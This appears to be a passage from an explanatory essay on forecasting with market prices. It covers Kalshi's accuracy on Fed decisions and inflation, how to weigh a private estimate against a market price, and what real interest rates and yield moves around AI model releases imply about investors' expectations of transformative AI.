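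The comparison also favors Kalshi because it uses the most likely outcome for Kalshi but the average for futures. Before the September 2026 meeting, futures implied a 93% chance of a quarter-point rise. The most likely outcome implied by that price was exactly right, while the average implied by the same price was 0.0175 points too low. When Diercks and colleagues used the average of Kalshi's probabilities instead, it was off by 0.01 points, the same as futures.

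Three Fed meetings ahead, or about 150 days, Kalshi's average error was very similar to that of the professionals in the New York Fed's Survey of Market Expectations. About 60 days ahead, Kalshi was slightly more accurate than futures. Its prices are also more up to date than the survey, which appears about every six weeks. For example, the chance of a July 2025 rate cut implied by Kalshi's prices rose to 25% after remarks by two Fed governors, then fell after a strong jobs report.

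Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi's forecasts of inflation and unemployment with the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg. The table shows each forecast's average error, in percentage points, on the day of the official release. Core inflation excludes food and energy.

| Figure | Bloomberg consensus | Kalshi average | Kalshi median | Kalshi's most likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
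| Consumer price inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

Kalshi's forecasts were significantly better than the economists' only for overall inflation, and by less than 0.02 percentage points. The median and the most likely outcome were better only at the 10% significance level, while the average was better at the 5% level when large errors counted for more. Diercks and colleagues made 18 such comparisons, so we would expect about two to be significant at the 10% level by chance, and three were. This suggests that Kalshi's traders did about as well as the economists.

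Diercks and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities were reliable across the full range of outcomes. If so, results should fall in the lowest tenth of the predicted distribution about a tenth of the time, and likewise for every other tenth. Fed decisions and core inflation roughly fitted this pattern. Unemployment and overall inflation came in low slightly too often, so prices had overstated the chance of high figures. This could be because traders value money more in bad times, or because the economy did better for a few years than people had reason to expect.

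This accuracy is surprising for such a small market. Swanson, Wang and Wu (2025), in *The Effects of Monetary Policy on Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that between July 2021 and January 2025 the typical contract on the Fed's rate had about six trades a day, worth a total of $1,207, though trading increased sharply as each meeting approached. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that such sums would hardly pay for original research. But Kalshi's traders can look up futures prices and economists' forecasts for free, so much of their accuracy may come from those sources. Trading has since grown, and Diercks and colleagues report a volume close to 100 million for a single Fed meeting.

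### What a short record cannot show

Kalshi's good record on monthly figures and Fed meetings is little evidence of how well it forecasts rare events. The exchange opened in 2021, and there has been no recession since then to test its recession odds. Suppose traders put the yearly chance of a recession at 5% when it is really 10%. Four years without a recession would then have a probability of 66%, compared with 81% if the traders were right, so four such years would barely help to show whether their estimate was accurate.

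The perfect record before Fed meetings covers only about 30 meetings, too few to rule out occasional errors. If the favored outcome failed to happen 5% of the time, there would still be about a 21% chance of 30 successes in a row.

Contracts on unlikely events also have less reliable prices because few people trade them, and the last price may be old. Kalshi's prices cannot go below 1 cent, so a contract on a one-in-a-thousand event costs at least ten times its average payout. In 2025, Kalshi's prices implied a much higher risk that GDP would fall over the year than surveys of economists did. GDP grew, but one year can't show whether traders overestimated the risk, paid extra for protection against it, or judged it better than the economists.

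The period since 2022 includes one big surprise, when the Fed raised rates that year much faster than futures prices had implied. But Diercks and colleagues tested forecasts of Fed decisions only up to about five months ahead. Traders could forecast well over those few months, revising their estimates from one meeting to the next, and still fail to foresee where rates would be a year later.

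## When is a forecaster right to disagree with the market?

A contract that pays $1 in a recession can cost 27 cents when the chance of a recession is only 20%, because traders pay extra for money that arrives in a slump. A forecaster who puts the chance at 20% may therefore agree with every trader about the odds, despite the higher price. Selling the contract at 27 cents earns 7 cents on average, but the losses come in recessions, and 7 cents may be no more than fair compensation for that risk.

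Estimating the chance of an event is therefore a different task from beating the market. An investor needs a price that is wrong by enough to cover trading costs, the risk and the wait. A forecaster only needs to know how likely the event is, and a price can be a poor guide to that even if nobody can profit from the error. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, and its contract on Kalshi can't trade below 1 cent. Someone who bets against it for a year puts up 99 cents for an expected gain of 0.9 cents, and could earn about four times as much from Treasury bills if the exchange pays no interest. The price can therefore stay at 1 cent, and the difficulty of profiting from the error is no reason to believe that the chance is 1%.

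### Five questions to ask of a price

How much a forecaster should defer to a market price depends on what outcome the asset pays on and over what horizon, who could profit by correcting the price, whether traders could use their winnings if the event occurred, and how large the risk premium is. The table shows these factors for two prices.

| Question | Contract on next week's Fed decision | S&P 500, read as a recession forecast |
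|---|---|---|
| What does it pay on? | The Fed's interest rate | Payouts by about 500 companies |
| Over what horizon? | Days | Decades |
| Who could profit by correcting it? | Anyone with better information, within days | Investors who can afford to wait, perhaps for years |
| Would the winnings be usable? | Yes | Yes |
| How large is the risk premium? | Very small | Large and changeable |

A forecaster who disagrees with the Fed contract should usually defer to it. Forecasters should defer much less to the S&P 500 when predicting a recession, because most of the index's value depends on things other than whether a recession is coming.

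A market's forecasts can be more reliable at one horizon than at another. Traders have predicted Fed decisions very well a day ahead, but in January 2026 they got even the direction of that year's rate changes wrong.

Traders have little reason to bet on an event that would leave them unable to use their winnings, even if they fear it. This matters most for catastrophes such as nuclear war.

Poor answers to these questions weaken the market's estimate without improving the forecaster's. To disagree, the forecaster also needs a specific reason beyond the news everyone has read, such as a risk premium that pushes the price in a known direction, or evidence that traders can't easily act on.

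### Combining a price with a private estimate

A forecaster rarely has to choose between the market's estimate and their own. One way to combine them is to average their log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

combined log-odds = w × L(own estimate) + (1 − w) × L(market's estimate)

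The weight w runs from 0, which means accepting the market's estimate, to 1, which means ignoring it.

Suppose the recession contract costs 27 cents. The forecaster first removes the risk premium, which leaves 20% if a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much in a recession. Their own study of the labor market suggests 40%, and they give it a weight of 0.25:

0.25 × L(0.40) + 0.75 × L(0.20) = 0.25 × (−0.41) + 0.75 × (−1.39) = −1.14

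probability = 1 / (1 + e^1.14) = 24%

If the forecaster had forgotten the risk premium and used 27%, the answer would have been 30%. That mistake would have changed the answer more than all their work on the labor market did.

A simple weighted average would have given 25%, which is hardly different. The choice of method matters more for rare events. If the market's estimate is 1% and the forecaster's is 20%, an equally weighted simple average is 10.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives 4.8%. The simple average would barely change if the market's estimate were ten times lower, at 0.1%.

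Averaging a forecaster's estimate with the market's makes sense when both rest on much the same evidence. If each rests on separate evidence pointing the same way, the combined estimate should be more extreme than either one. Suppose the usual chance of a recession is 10%, and the market and the forecaster have each found different evidence that raises it to 20%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25, so together they raise the chance to 36%, while an average would leave it at 20%. Forecasters seldom have evidence as independent as this, because traders can see most of what they see.

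The forecaster's track record should set the weight, w. Suppose the market's estimate was 20% and the forecaster's was 40% on each of 20 past questions. If four of the events happened, matching the market's estimate, w should be 0. If eight happened, w should be 1. If five happened, w should be about 0.3. One event can change the weight that much, so 20 questions are far too few. Even a forecaster who was exactly right to say 30% whenever the market's estimate was 20% would need more than 300 unrelated questions to show, by squared-error scores, that the advantage was probably not luck.

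Most forecasters should therefore start with a small weight on their own estimates and raise it slowly. In judging their record, they should count only estimates that they wrote down before looking at the price, on questions similar to the new one. The best weight also depends on whether they make the same mistakes as the market. If a forecaster's errors are typically twice as large as the market's, the best weight is 0.2 when the two sets of errors are uncorrelated and zero when their correlation is 0.5.

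### Interest rates as a forecast of transformative AI

Some forecasters expect AI to change the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, perhaps within a decade or two. They call this transformative AI. In a post of January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that bond investors evidently do not expect it soon, because long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, were low. They developed the argument in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). It rests on a standard formula:

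r = ρ + θg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The symbol ρ is impatience, the return people want simply for waiting. The symbol θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of human extinction. (The paper includes δ in ρ.)

With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 30% a year, it is 31%, because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. A 5% yearly chance of extinction, with growth still at 2%, would raise the rate to about 8%, because people who may not live to spend their savings also save less. Expecting either much faster growth or a higher risk of extinction should therefore raise real rates.

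Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, and governments might seize the profits from a successful AI. Even fast growth could raise or lower share prices, because it raises both payouts and the discount rate. For example, if expected growth rises by one percentage point and θ is 1, the discount rate also rises by one point, and the share worth 4 / (0.07 − 0.03), or 100, keeps its price. If θ is 2, the discount rate rises by two points, and the price falls to 4 / (0.09 − 0.04), or 80.

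Investors might also think that transformative AI is possible but not certain. Chow and colleagues used a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which the yearly chance of its arrival rose from 2% to 4%. They assumed a 15% chance that it would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30% a year. In their model, this forecast raised the 30-year real rate from 2.8% to 5.9%, while a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would have added 6.5 percentage points to the rate. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also used interest rates as evidence that investors thought such technology unlikely.

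### Does faster growth raise real rates?

The formula is standard, but earlier studies had found only a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues thought the problem was measurement, since most researchers had to guess how much inflation people had expected. They used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Higher yields on these bonds tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. The periods overlap and the four economies move together, so there are far fewer independent cases than points on the charts.

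The 2023 paper added professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. Where forecasters expected GDP to grow one percentage point faster over ten years, yields on inflation-linked bonds were about 0.6 points higher. In the much larger group of countries where the paper estimated real rates by subtracting expected inflation from ordinary bond yields, the difference was only 0.2 points, and expected growth explained 1% of the variation in real rates. A test of causation using patent announcements was still unfinished.

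This evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. If a percentage point of growth adds only half a point to the real rate, 30% growth would imply a rate of about 16% instead of 31%. Even 16% would be far above anything in the data. But the countries studied never expected growth near 30%, so nobody can check whether the relationship holds that far.

The evidence on extinction is less direct, because researchers can only observe how people respond to their own risk of death. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment increased their life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

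### Objections to reading AI forecasts from bonds

Few investors expect either explosive growth or extinction, and those who do may not have enough money to move the market for US government debt. Chow and colleagues reply that there would be plenty of profit to attract other investors. If real interest rates were three percentage points too low, correcting them would cut the value of privately held Treasuries by about $2 trillion, or by $1 trillion if only long-term rates rose. They think professional traders are unlikely to overlook so much money.

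Critics answer that the bet pays too late. An investor who bets against bonds and is right about AI may collect only after AI has made everyone rich or killed them. Critics say this investor would do better to spend more now, but one person's spending is too small to raise interest rates. Defenders of the bet reply that it pays as soon as other investors change their minds, which could be years before the technology arrives. It would fail to pay only if extinction came almost overnight, with no warning that markets could react to. And people who expect extinction can gain by borrowing and spending now, whether or not the market corrects.

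The reply works if investors' beliefs change gradually and soon. It is weaker if they take 15 years to change, because a fund's clients may leave long before then, and the final payoff may come too late to help the fund.

The bet has made money, though possibly for reasons unrelated to AI. The 30-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% in March 2026. A fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds loses about 20% of its value for each one-point rise in that yield, so it would have lost roughly 23%, before interest. Someone who bet against the fund because of AI would have beaten the market, but not necessarily because their forecast was better.

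Another objection is that AI might enrich only a small elite, leaving everyone else with good reason to save. Chow and colleagues respond that asset prices give more weight to wealthy investors, whose wish to spend would push rates up. Growth might also fail to reduce the value of an extra dollar. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms, and the economist Philip Trammell has shown that a steady supply of new products could keep an extra dollar valuable no matter how rich people become. A comment on the post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepts that this weakens the argument but not that it refutes it, because most investors who expected such growth would probably still expect an extra dollar to matter less to them.

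Uncertainty about growth can also lower rates. In the paper's formula for uncertain growth, the real rate falls by half of θ² times the variance of growth. If θ is 1, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points lowers the rate by half a point. If AI raised expected growth by half a point but also made growth that uncertain, the two effects on the rate would cancel out.

### What bond yields did when new AI models came out

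Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at changes in yields instead of their level. The latest version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major AI model. If investors thought that each release made explosive growth or extinction more likely, yields should have risen. Instead, they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. An earlier version, limited to releases in 2023 and 2024, also found a fall.

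To check whether this was chance, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, the random dates produced changes as large as the real ones about 4% of the time with a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13% of the time with a window of 30. A second test that didn't assume anything about how companies time their releases gave weaker results.

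They also used forecasts from the website Metaculus to separate releases that brought forward the expected arrival of general AI from those that pushed it back. Yields fell mainly after the 17 releases that brought it forward, while the 13 that pushed it back had no significant effect. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no clear reaction to either group.

If the formula applies directly, the average release lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, expected growth would fall by 1.5 points, or the chance of an extreme outcome by almost 3 points. Improvements in AI are unlikely to have made investors so gloomy about growth, and Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations. AI may shift income to wealthy people who save more of it, which would lower interest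 rates even if the economy grew faster. Another possible explanation, which Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that faster growth would make the government's debt safer, but the cost of insuring against a US default hardly moved around the releases.

Thirty dates is a small sample for three eventful years, and one of them came four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. When Andrews and Farboodi removed any three dates, yields still fell after encouraging releases, though the fall was not always statistically significant. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of models that companies kept private but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

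If good news about AI can lower yields, a low yield is not straightforward evidence that investors expect little from AI. The study weakens the argument about extreme cases less, because the effects it measured are around a tenth of a percentage point, while confident expectations of 30% growth should raise yields by many points.

### Real rates in late 2026

The yield on 10-year inflation-linked Treasuries was 2.95% in early December 2026 (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. The 2026 yield is almost exactly what the formula gives for 2% growth and no transformative AI. But the match could be a coincidence, because in 2022 the same model, with no AI in it, gave a 30-year rate more than a percentage point above the actual one.

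AI may account for part of the rise in real rates without anyone expecting explosive growth, because technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers. A bank study quoted by Reuters predicted that rising productivity and large investment needs would keep real rates higher. The war with Iran, inflation and the Fed's response are other likely causes. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that most of the increase in 10-year yields between late February, just before the war, and September was in real rates. Real rates can also move quickly. *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported a rise from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days in November.

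Suppose investors see a 10% chance that, by the time a ten-year bond pays out, AI will have killed them or made them so rich that the money is worthless to them. They will pay at most 10% less for the bond, which raises its annual yield by about 1.1 percentage points.

| Chance that AI makes the payment worthless | Most it can add to a 10-year yield | Most it can add to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
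| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 3 points | 1 point |
| 50% | 7 points | 2.3 points |

If investors saw a 50% chance within ten years, it would be hard to miss, because with the yield at 2.95%, the real rate without AI would have to be about −4%. A 10% chance would be easy to miss, since it would raise the 10-year yield by less than the yield has risen since 2022, and that rise has several other explanations. Halperin takes a similar view in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He thinks real rates are strong evidence against 30% growth in the near future, but that it would be hard to tell from them whether investors expected 5%.

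A forecaster who puts the chance of transformative AI within ten years at 10% is therefore not clearly disagreeing with the bond market. A forecaster who puts it at 50% is disagreeing, and needs to explain why traders have missed it or can't profit from it. If that forecaster takes the market's estimate to be 5% and averages the two in log odds with equal weight, the combined estimate is 19%. But the 5% and the equal weights are guesses, because neither bond traders nor AI forecasters have any record of predicting explosive growth or extinction. The closest substitute is their record on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as how quickly AI improves and whether economic growth speeds up.
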